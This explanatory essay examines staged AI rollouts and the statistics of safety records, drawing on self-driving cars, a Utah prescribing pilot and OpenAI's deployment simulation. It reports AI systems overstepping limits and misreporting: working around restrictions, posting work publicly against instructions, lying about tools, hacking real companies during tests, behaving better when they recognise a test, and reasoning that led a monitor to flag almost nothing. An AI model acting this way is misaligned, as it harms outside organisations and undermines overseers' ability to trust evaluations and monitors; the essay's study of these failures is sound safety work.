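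Google also released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. On 30 September it gave access only to vetted cybersecurity experts, and its chief AI architect wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Thirteen days later, the company opened Argon to developers and businesses, and to paying subscribers in the Gemini app, Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*.

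In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI also describes a limited release that it had to reverse. Some of its staff had been using a model built to work alone for long periods, and the model sometimes worked around restrictions, which earlier tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all those they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access.

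The rollout worked as intended, since OpenAI found the problem while few people were using the model. But in one case the model posted its work on a public website against instructions, and other people had used its method before OpenAI removed the post. The method happened to be useful, so the leak did little damage. The replay was also a limited test, because it covered only situations where OpenAI already knew something had gone wrong.

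### When access widens

None of these companies announced a rate of harm or a number of incidents that would decide the next step. OpenAI said only that it expected GPT-5.6 to become more widely available "in the coming weeks". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that this depended on the limited release going well (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Google said it would gather feedback from testers before offering Argon to paid API customers and AI Ultra subscribers, but gave no date for a general launch (Kanchwala, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*).

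OpenAI's general policy is no more exact. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

The companies have reasons to rely on judgement here, since they don't know what kind of failure to expect and the GPT-4o episode shows that a numerical criterion can support the wrong decision. But without a published rule, outsiders can't tell whether a company moved to the next stage because the evidence was good or because a competitor had released something. A company could publish the conditions under which it would stop, such as any confirmed serious attack, and still use its judgement about when to expand the rollout.

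A more basic difficulty is that the first users of these models differ from later ones, so the two groups are not exchangeable in the statistical sense. Google's early users come through its Fairwind Program, which favours defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 members of the public would try to use a model for hacking, and none of the approved users would. A trial with the approved users would then show no hacking, however long it ran.

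Ordinary software rollouts usually avoid this problem. Li, Mao and Bojinov note that companies typically choose the users for each stage at random from all their customers, so the first 1% resemble everyone else. An AI company could do the same, but a random 1% of the public would include some hackers. The same circularity therefore arises, because the company has to choose between a group that is safe to expose and a group that shows how the public will behave.

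A trusted group can still reveal failures that don't depend on bad intentions, such as the unwanted actions OpenAI's staff encountered. Early access also gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool, whether or not it reveals anything about the public. How much this helps depends on how fast the defenders can work. A bank might use Argon to find a flaw on the first day and still need more than 13 days to fix it on every machine.

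Companies can also restrict what a model does rather than who may use it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to release the model generally but offer advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and then to a wider programme for defenders. The company can then learn from ordinary users how the rest of the model behaves, while fewer people have access to its most dangerous abilities. This works only if the safeguards on those abilities withstand use by the public, and the testers can't show that they will.

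## What a record of safe operation supports

An operator who finishes one stage without an incident has to decide whether that is good enough evidence for a larger one. Suppose a system has handled *n* cases without a failure, where a failure is a case that ends in a violation. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The rate may be zero, or it may be fairly high and the operator lucky. Statisticians therefore look for the rate at which this much luck would have a chance of only 5%:

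(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. (The 59 harmful drafts that an operator needed for a high-probability conformal guarantee come from the same calculation.)

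The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record would occur at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the operator had reason to believe beforehand.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

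If the first 100 prescriptions are all acceptable, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of bad ones. If the first 500 are all acceptable, the limit falls to about 0.6%. At the 3% limit, 12 of the next 400 patients would get a bad prescription before a physician looked at it. At the 0.6% limit, 60 of the next 10,000 patients would.

The first stage is a good way around the circularity because the physician sees each prescription before the patient gets it, so the company can count the AI's mistakes while they do little harm. The last stage produces evidence much more slowly. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, 0.6% of them are bad, and the physician checks a sample of 20. Each week's sample would have only an 11% chance of including a bad prescription, so the physician would take about nine weeks on average to find the first. By then, about ten patients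 would have received a bad prescription.

These limits are probably tolerable for acne creams, since most bad choices will irritate the skin or fail to work, and the patient can stop using the cream. The same 500 patients would be far too few for a drug where one mistake in 200 could kill somebody. The record also depends on what the physician can see, and a prescription that looks reasonable on the day may still cause a reaction three weeks later. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which sets the pilot's terms, lasts 12 months, provides for outside auditors to validate the statistics, and forbids the company from disclaiming liability for physical harm from the AI's outputs.

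### The size of the next stage

The rule of three gives little support for expansion. A failure rate at the rule's upper limit would produce three failures on average if the next stage has as many cases as the record, and 30 if it has ten times as many. An operator who wanted to keep the expected number to 0.03 or less could add only one new case for every hundred in the record.

A simple Bayesian calculation isn't much more encouraging. Suppose the operator starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* cases without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next *n* is about 50%, whether *n* is a hundred or a million. The chance for the next *n*/10 is about 9%.

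To justify more than the record alone supports, the operator has to use what they knew before deployment. The ramp-up algorithms for staged rollouts do this with a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible value of the unknown quantity. But few people could defend one for a very low failure rate, and when a record contains no failures, the details of the prior can determine the answer.

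In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system has no faults. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced the idea in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

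### A worked example

Suppose an operator is 90% confident that a system has no faults and so would never fail. If it does have faults, it fails at some unknown rate *q*. The system has now handled *n* cases without a failure, and the operator wants to know the chance of a failure in the next *n*.

1. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would get through *n* cases without failing, which is (1 − *q*)^*n*.
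2. The chance of the clean record is 0.9 + 0.1*x*, since a fault-free system always produces one and a faulty system does so with probability *x*.
3. The chance of a clean record followed by a failure in the next *n* cases is 0.1 × (*x* − *x*²), because the chance that a faulty system survives all 2*n* cases is *x*².
4. Dividing the third step by the second gives the chance of a failure, given the clean record: 0.1 × (*x* − *x*²) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*).
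5. The operator doesn't know *x*, so they take the value that makes this chance largest, about 0.487. The result is 0.1 × (0.487 − 0.237) / 0.949, or about 2.6%.

Suppose a system has a chance *x* of handling *n* cases without failing, and each case carries the same independent risk. The chance that it handles the first *n* cases safely and then fails during the next *n* is *x* − *x*². This chance is highest for a moderately bad system, because a very bad one would almost certainly fail in the first *n* cases and a very good one is unlikely to fail in the next *n*. If the system runs for only *n*/10 more cases, the chance becomes *x* − *x*^1.1, which is at most about 3.5%.

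The table gives the results for other starting beliefs.

| Prior confidence that the system has no faults | Worst-case chance of a failure in the next *n*/10 cases | In the next *n* | In the next 5*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | up to 100% | up to 100% | up to 100% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 17% | 35% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| 99% | 0.04% | 0.25% | 0.6% |

An operator with no prior confidence gets no guarantee, because the clean record could always have come from a bad system that got lucky. The 90% prior confidence therefore has to come from evidence gathered before deployment. An operator who became 90% confident by watching 1,000 clean cases can't also put those cases into the formula, because that would count them twice.

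The percentages also don't depend on *n*. A record of ten cases gives the same 2.6% for the next ten cases as a record of ten million gives for the next ten million.

### Confidence bootstrapping

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses this calculation to plan a rollout. The operator chooses an acceptable risk for the next stage, and the worst-case prior determines how long that stage can be. With 90% prior confidence and an acceptable risk of 5%, the next stage can be three times as long as the record so far. After 1,000 clean cases, the operator can allow 3,000 more. If those are clean too, the record is 4,000 cases and the next stage can have 12,000.

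If the 90% is justified, the chance of any failure over all the stages is at most 10%, since only a faulty system can fail. But the method doesn't reduce the risk in the very first cases, because there is no record yet. The worst-case risk is then 10% even for a single case, and the operator has to accept it or find more evidence.

A growing fleet uses up its allowance sooner than one of constant size. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five autonomous vehicles for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months. With 92% prior confidence and an acceptable risk of 5%, this record supports five times as much future operation, or 600 vehicle-months. That would last the five vehicles ten years. If the company instead adds ten vehicles a month, it lasts about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year extends this to about 15 months, during which the company collects more evidence.

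What a record of safe operation supports depends on whether the prior confidence is justified. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests starting with the fraction of earlier systems, developed and verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults. This is a sensible starting point, but finding that fraction required operating those earlier systems for a long time.

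Experts have also been badly wrong about systems they had checked at great expense. Bishop and colleagues cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. A later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), adds the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

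High confidence that a system has no faults is plausible only for simple systems, such as a program that brakes a factory vehicle when a fixed obstacle gets too close. Bishop and colleagues don't think it is plausible for self-driving cars on public roads, which rely on machine learning in complicated traffic. It would be even less plausible for a chatbot, since users keep finding new ways to get harmful answers. In a pilot like Utah's, engineers might become 90% confident that a short program for rejecting any drug not on the permitted list has no faults, but they could hardly be 90% confident that an AI will never misjudge a patient's skin.

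The assessor can instead claim that the failure rate is probably below some very small number. This is more believable, but it limits how far a clean record can lower the predicted failure rate. If the number is 1 in 1,000, the worst case always includes a system that fails exactly that often, so even a million clean cases won't bring the prediction below 1 in 1,000. The operator then needs other evidence, such as further verification, to justify a smaller number.

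There is also an ethical objection to bootstrapping. If ten operators are each justifiably 90% confident in their systems, about one of them is running a faulty system, and its first users will discover the fault. Whether that is acceptable depends on how a failure would affect them, which the calculation does not include.

### Evidence from self-driving cars

Researchers have applied these ideas most thoroughly to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 / 0.0000000109, by the rule of three). Researchers at the RAND Corporation published this figure in 2016. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance, according to Strigini (2021).

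Zhao, Salako and colleagues worked out how prior confidence changes the requirement. They imagined a company aiming to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers.

| Starting point | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| Rule of three, no prior | 275 million |
| 90% confident that the goal has been met | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the goal has been met | 476 million |

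In the second row, a company starts with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, and needs 95%, or 19 to 1, so the record only has to roughly double the odds. Sixty-nine million miles without a death are enough, because cars no safer than the average human driver would have only a 47% chance of driving that far without one. Most of the final 95% comes from the initial 90%. A company that starts with 10% confidence needs a record that multiplies the odds by 171, which takes seven times as many miles.

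Far more miles are needed once deaths occur. After 43 deaths, showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles under the RAND approach and about 79 billion under the conservative one. The deaths are strong evidence against the initial belief that the cars are 100 times safer, so this belief no longer reduces the number of miles needed.

Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, as well as more than 10 billion in simulation. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have an 80% chance of driving 20 million miles without a death. A much larger fleet could collect the evidence quickly. Ten thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover 275 million miles in under seven months. By then the cars would already be in wide use, so the evidence would come from the deployment it was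 supposed to justify.

Less serious crashes can provide evidence sooner. If one type of crash is 100 times as common as a fatal one, a fleet needs only a hundredth of the distance, 2.75 million miles without such a crash, to show that its rate is no worse than that of human drivers. In practice a large fleet will have some of these crashes, and a hundred are enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. This is probably the best evidence available for a new fleet, but it is indirect evidence about deaths, because a car could avoid nearly every minor collision and still have a rare fault that makes it drive into a lorry at full speed.

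### Clusters, missed failures and vague logs

These calculations all assume that cases are independent, but failures often come in clusters. A storm may cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, and many users may copy the same jailbreak. A long record without failures may therefore show only that no such storm or jailbreak has happened yet.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied how doubt about whether test cases are independent affects an assessor's confidence in a system. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that the system fails at most once in 100,000 cases and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor is sure that the cases are independent, each failure-free case raises their confidence toward 100%. If the assessor has some doubt, worst-case confidence rises for a while and then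 falls. After a very long run without an observed failure, the assessor has to seriously consider that the test cases were too easy or that nobody noticed the failures.

Confidence doesn't fall in this way if the system may be free of faults, but it is still limited. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that a reactor's protection software has no faults and thinks there is a 10% chance that outcomes come in clusters. Salako and Zhao's formula then limits worst-case confidence to about 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, however many tests the software passes.

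If reviewers have the same chance *d* of noticing each failure, a clean record of *n* cases limits the true failure rate to about 3/(*n* × *d*). If the physician in the Utah example overlooked half of the bad prescriptions, the limit after 500 patients would rise from 0.6% to 1.2%. Somebody therefore also has to measure the physician's accuracy, perhaps by slipping known mistakes into the review.

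Vague records can also mislead an assessor who is trying to be careful. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Many logs record a failure but not its kind.

Taking the type of failure into account makes no difference while the record is clean, but it can matter enormously after one failure. In the most extreme comparison, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who ignores the type of failure needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain the previous level of confidence, while one who considers it needs about 10 trillion. If the second assessor also thinks a good monitor might never make this kind of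 mistake, no number is enough, because the one failure might prove that the monitor is bad.

These figures are far beyond what any monitor will log, and they come from the worst possible priors. Still, a method that is conservative for the data it uses can be optimistic compared with an analysis of fuller data, so operators should record what went wrong as well as how often.

### Changed conditions

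A record also applies only to conditions like those in which the operator collected it. A summer of safe driving is little evidence that a car is safe on ice. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much of an old record an operator can reuse when there is good reason to think the new conditions are no harder.

In one example, a car moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80% confident that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor wants to show that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, and with no winter record, the worst-case confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120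 more from summer would.

More winter driving would add very little, because confidence levels off at a value that depends on the assessor's prior beliefs. This example is calculated without data from real cars, so the ratio of roughly eight to one won't hold elsewhere. But it shows that an old record can still count as evidence, though for less than its full length. The assessor also has to justify the 90%, for instance with weather and traffic statistics, which are available before the car drives in the new season. Comparable statistics rarely exist for the users of a new chatbot.

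### Model updates

Strictly speaking, the count of cases without a failure restarts at zero after each update, because the update changes the system and the earlier record belongs to the old one. An operator who handles 10,000 cases a month and replaces the model every month can never use the rule of three to support an upper limit on the failure rate below 0.03%, even after ten years without a failure.

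The operator can do better if it has good reason to believe that the update made nothing worse. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the company whose cars have driven 69 million miles without a death installs new software and again wants 95% confidence that its cars are as safe as human drivers.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
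| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is surprising because the old version needed only 69 million miles. The old version needed fewer because the company had 90% confidence in its design before it drove at all. For the new version, the calculation includes only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. If the company can justify 90% confidence in the new software too, it would do better to restart the calculation from that figure.

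For a language model, even 80% may be hard to justify. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had looked good in most of its tests. Developers can sometimes keep the safety record relevant after a model update by leaving a separate safety monitor unchanged. This helps if the monitor prevents most of the harm, but a new model may make different mistakes, including some the old monitor can't detect.

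Some analysts look at the trend over many versions instead. Self-driving car companies have counted disengagements, the occasions when control passes from the car to its human driver, and the rate has tended to fall as the software improves. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) forecast this rate from 51 months of Waymo's data. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests, but warn against reading a falling rate as proof of safety. As a car gets better, its driver may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when necessary. Disengagements would then become rarer partly because the driver was missing some dangers.

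## Using earlier deployments and realistic tests as substitutes

A company that replaces its chatbot's model can't assume the old model's safety record applies to the new one, but it can have the new model answer messages from old conversations and look at the results. No user sees these answers, so a harmful one does no damage. The operator of a content filter could use the harmful answers to calibrate the filter's threshold before the new model has any users.

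OpenAI published a method of this kind, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
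3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for the AI grader that counts each kind, and record the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The last step comes too late to protect that model's first users, but it shows the company how far to trust its next forecast.

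The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. The researchers used only ChatGPT conversations whose users let OpenAI learn from their data, and excluded enterprise accounts, OpenAI's own staff and conversations with attached files. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence about how often the model misbehaves when, for example, a law firm uploads contracts.

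### How good the forecasts were

A forecast can be useful even if it shows only whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already uses in launch decisions. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts predicted 7. (Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the prompts gave no prediction.)

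Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, so an operator can't count on being right 12 times out of 13. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts were right in 16.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the actual rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 7. Assuming that every rate will stay the same as under the old model takes much less work. In a publicly preregistered test, Williams and colleagues scored both methods by the probability each had given to the observed counts. Averaged over the 20 behaviours, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence of an improvement).

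| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate per 100,000 replies | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting known falsehoods as facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

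The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools very well, which became three times as common. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low and predicted the wrong direction of change. A company that tolerated 10 cases per 100,000 would have expected to stay well within its limit, but the actual rate would have been more than three times that limit.

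Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of GPT-5.2, so assuming no change is hard to improve on. For 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change did. But this comparison favours the simulation, because it leaves out the cases where assuming no change works best.

The timing of the forecasts also matters for a pre-deployment guarantee. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before seeing the outcomes. The revised forecasts clearly beat the estimates from the challenging prompts, although correcting an error in those estimates later narrowed the gap. The March forecasts, the only ones available on release day, did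 not beat either alternative by a statistically significant amount.

The right safety margin also depends on whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low and 7 too high. None was too high by a factor of more than 1.5, but 5 were too low by a factor of more than 2. An operator could allow for this by multiplying every forecast by a safety factor. A factor of 4 would have been enough for 19 of the behaviours, but calculator hacking would have required a factor of 21. By the ranking argument behind conformal calibration, a factor of 21 would also cover a 21st behaviour with a probability of 20/21, or about 95%, provided its error was exchangeable with the other 20. Exchangeability is doubtful for a behaviour that first appears in a new model.

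### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product or because users' conversations have changed. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations matched those in real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the environment. They measured the effect of changed conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's replies in these replays with its replies to messages users had sent to GPT-5.2.

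The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the replays and the software behind the live product, and they have since fixed it.

Operators can look for such errors before a release by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model. If the replay doesn't reproduce that model's known rates, something is wrong with the simulation. The check can miss errors, since a new model may use a tool in ways the old one never did. Errors from changed conversations are harder to deal with, because nobody can measure them until people have used the new model.

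Those errors were small in this comparison, but it covered only GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, two similar versions of one product, and conversations from less than four months. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. For example, if a new chatbot can place orders and the old one couldn't, the old conversations will contain few requests to buy anything.

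The method also generates only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how the user would respond. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That result may hold for ordinary users, but an attacker who gets a refusal will usually try again with different wording.

### Behaviour too rare to appear

OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. When a behaviour never appears in the replays, the method still gives it a small positive rate:

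forecast = (number of failures + ½) / (number of replays + 1)

With no failures in 200,000 replays, the forecast is 0.25 failures per 100,000, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5, six times as high. The forecast is a best guess, so an operator setting a safety margin should use the upper limit.

Finding a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has listed takes more examples. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations, assuming they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The audit found no new kinds. But in a service that sends a million replies a day, a behaviour slightly rarer than one in 35,000 replies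 would still occur nearly 30 times a day.

The assumption about the audit has limited support. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of that release, it found the behaviour. They acknowledge that this is a single success and that the behaviour was fairly common.

Catastrophic failures may be far rarer. To support an upper limit of 1 in 10 million on their rate, an operator would need about 30 million replays without a failure, though this would at least use computing time rather than expose 30 million people to the risk. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and correcting for the selection afterwards, as in importance weighting. But if none of the old conversations could trigger a particular failure, replaying them more often won't reveal it.

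### Public conversations as a substitute

A company launching its first chatbot has no past conversations of its own, but it can use public ones. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in real use.

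The predictions were surprisingly good for such old data, with about 95% within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. WildChat conversations also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although they predate the behaviour. In a related comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations.

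A factor of 11 is still a large safety margin. A start-up with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 would want a WildChat forecast below about 1 in 11,000. It would also have to assume that its users resemble ChatGPT's, because Sheahan and Carroll could check their predictions only against OpenAI's products.

WildChat was a much worse guide to six behaviours that the researchers associate with agents (systems that carry out tasks using tools), such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. But they also give an average error of only a factor of 3.6 for a group of eight behaviours that includes all six, so they must have calculated the two figures differently, and the 37 is probably best treated as rough. WildChat is weak here because about two thirds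 of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and hardly any involve long tasks with tools.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can make test results misleading. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, test cases and deployment cases are not exchangeable. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. The measured rate will then be 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too low, and running more tests would make the operator more confident in that figure without correcting it.

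A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found that language models often recognise evaluations. Williams and colleagues cite this study and measured three signs of such recognition in GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asked directly, classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
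| The model's written reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model's written reasoning discusses how people oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The replayed conversations were much closer to real use than the purpose-built tests, presumably because real people wrote the messages. The first row shows how well the model can recognise a test when asked, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about being tested while answering. The 26.8% in the second row comes almost entirely from one large test about sabotage, and the model never mentioned an alignment test in several of the others. The last two rows also depend on the model writing down what influences its behaviour, which it may not do.

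In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the financial news site Upstox, Anthropic said that awareness of being tested had a "moderate effect" on the model's behaviour. The model generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic did not think this had kept it from finding important problems, partly because it also had evidence from pilot deployments. That is reasonable, but a pilot deployment already exposes people to the model.

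### Tests that reached real systems

Using the real internet can make a test more convincing, but several companies found in 2026 that it can also be dangerous. In a typical cybersecurity test, evaluators ask a model to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They often switch off the safeguards that public versions have, to see everything the model can do.

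In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during such tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an outside partner's configuration error had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

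According to Shepparton News, one of Meta's models exploited a weakness in another organisation's service, and Meta blamed a similar error by the testing company Irregular. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Irregular had invented a company for its tests, but the name matched a real internet domain. Google said the model caused no damage and stopped once it determined that the companies were real.

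In OpenAI's case, an AI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown weakness, rather than through a connection someone had left open, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Isolating a test is therefore also a safety margin, and whether it is adequate depends on what the model can do, which is often what the evaluators are trying to find out.

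The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people or organisations. The institute has since ended the practice.

Google does not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment. In July, Anthropic similarly described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It revised this view after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with edited evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A company's first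 judgement of such an incident should therefore carry limited weight.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company has since built simulated versions of the incidents and added them to its standard tests. In one, the model has to find hidden data that it can't reach without breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

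These percentages are hard to turn into a forecast, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar situations arise in deployment. In every harmful run, the model had also written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. The test may therefore overstate how often the models would do the same to systems they recognised as real. The tests of Opus 4.6, by contrast, may have understated its misbehaviour. An operator who knows only that a model recognises tests therefore can't tell whether to adjust the results up or down.

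A model's written reasoning can also mislead the program that checks the model. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Deployment Simulation could have the same problem, because its graders also read the model's reasoning when they look for dishonesty.

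### Realistic tests without real effects

In October 2026, Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, this time in internal use as well as in evaluations. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form that it should not have and had worked around restrictions on data access (Anthropic, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). The company considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and said their effects had been minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

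Running tests without web access protects other people's websites, but it makes the tests less like deployment, where agents use the live web. Such tests can't show how a model treats a real website's restrictions, and if they imitate the web crudely, the model may realize it is being tested.

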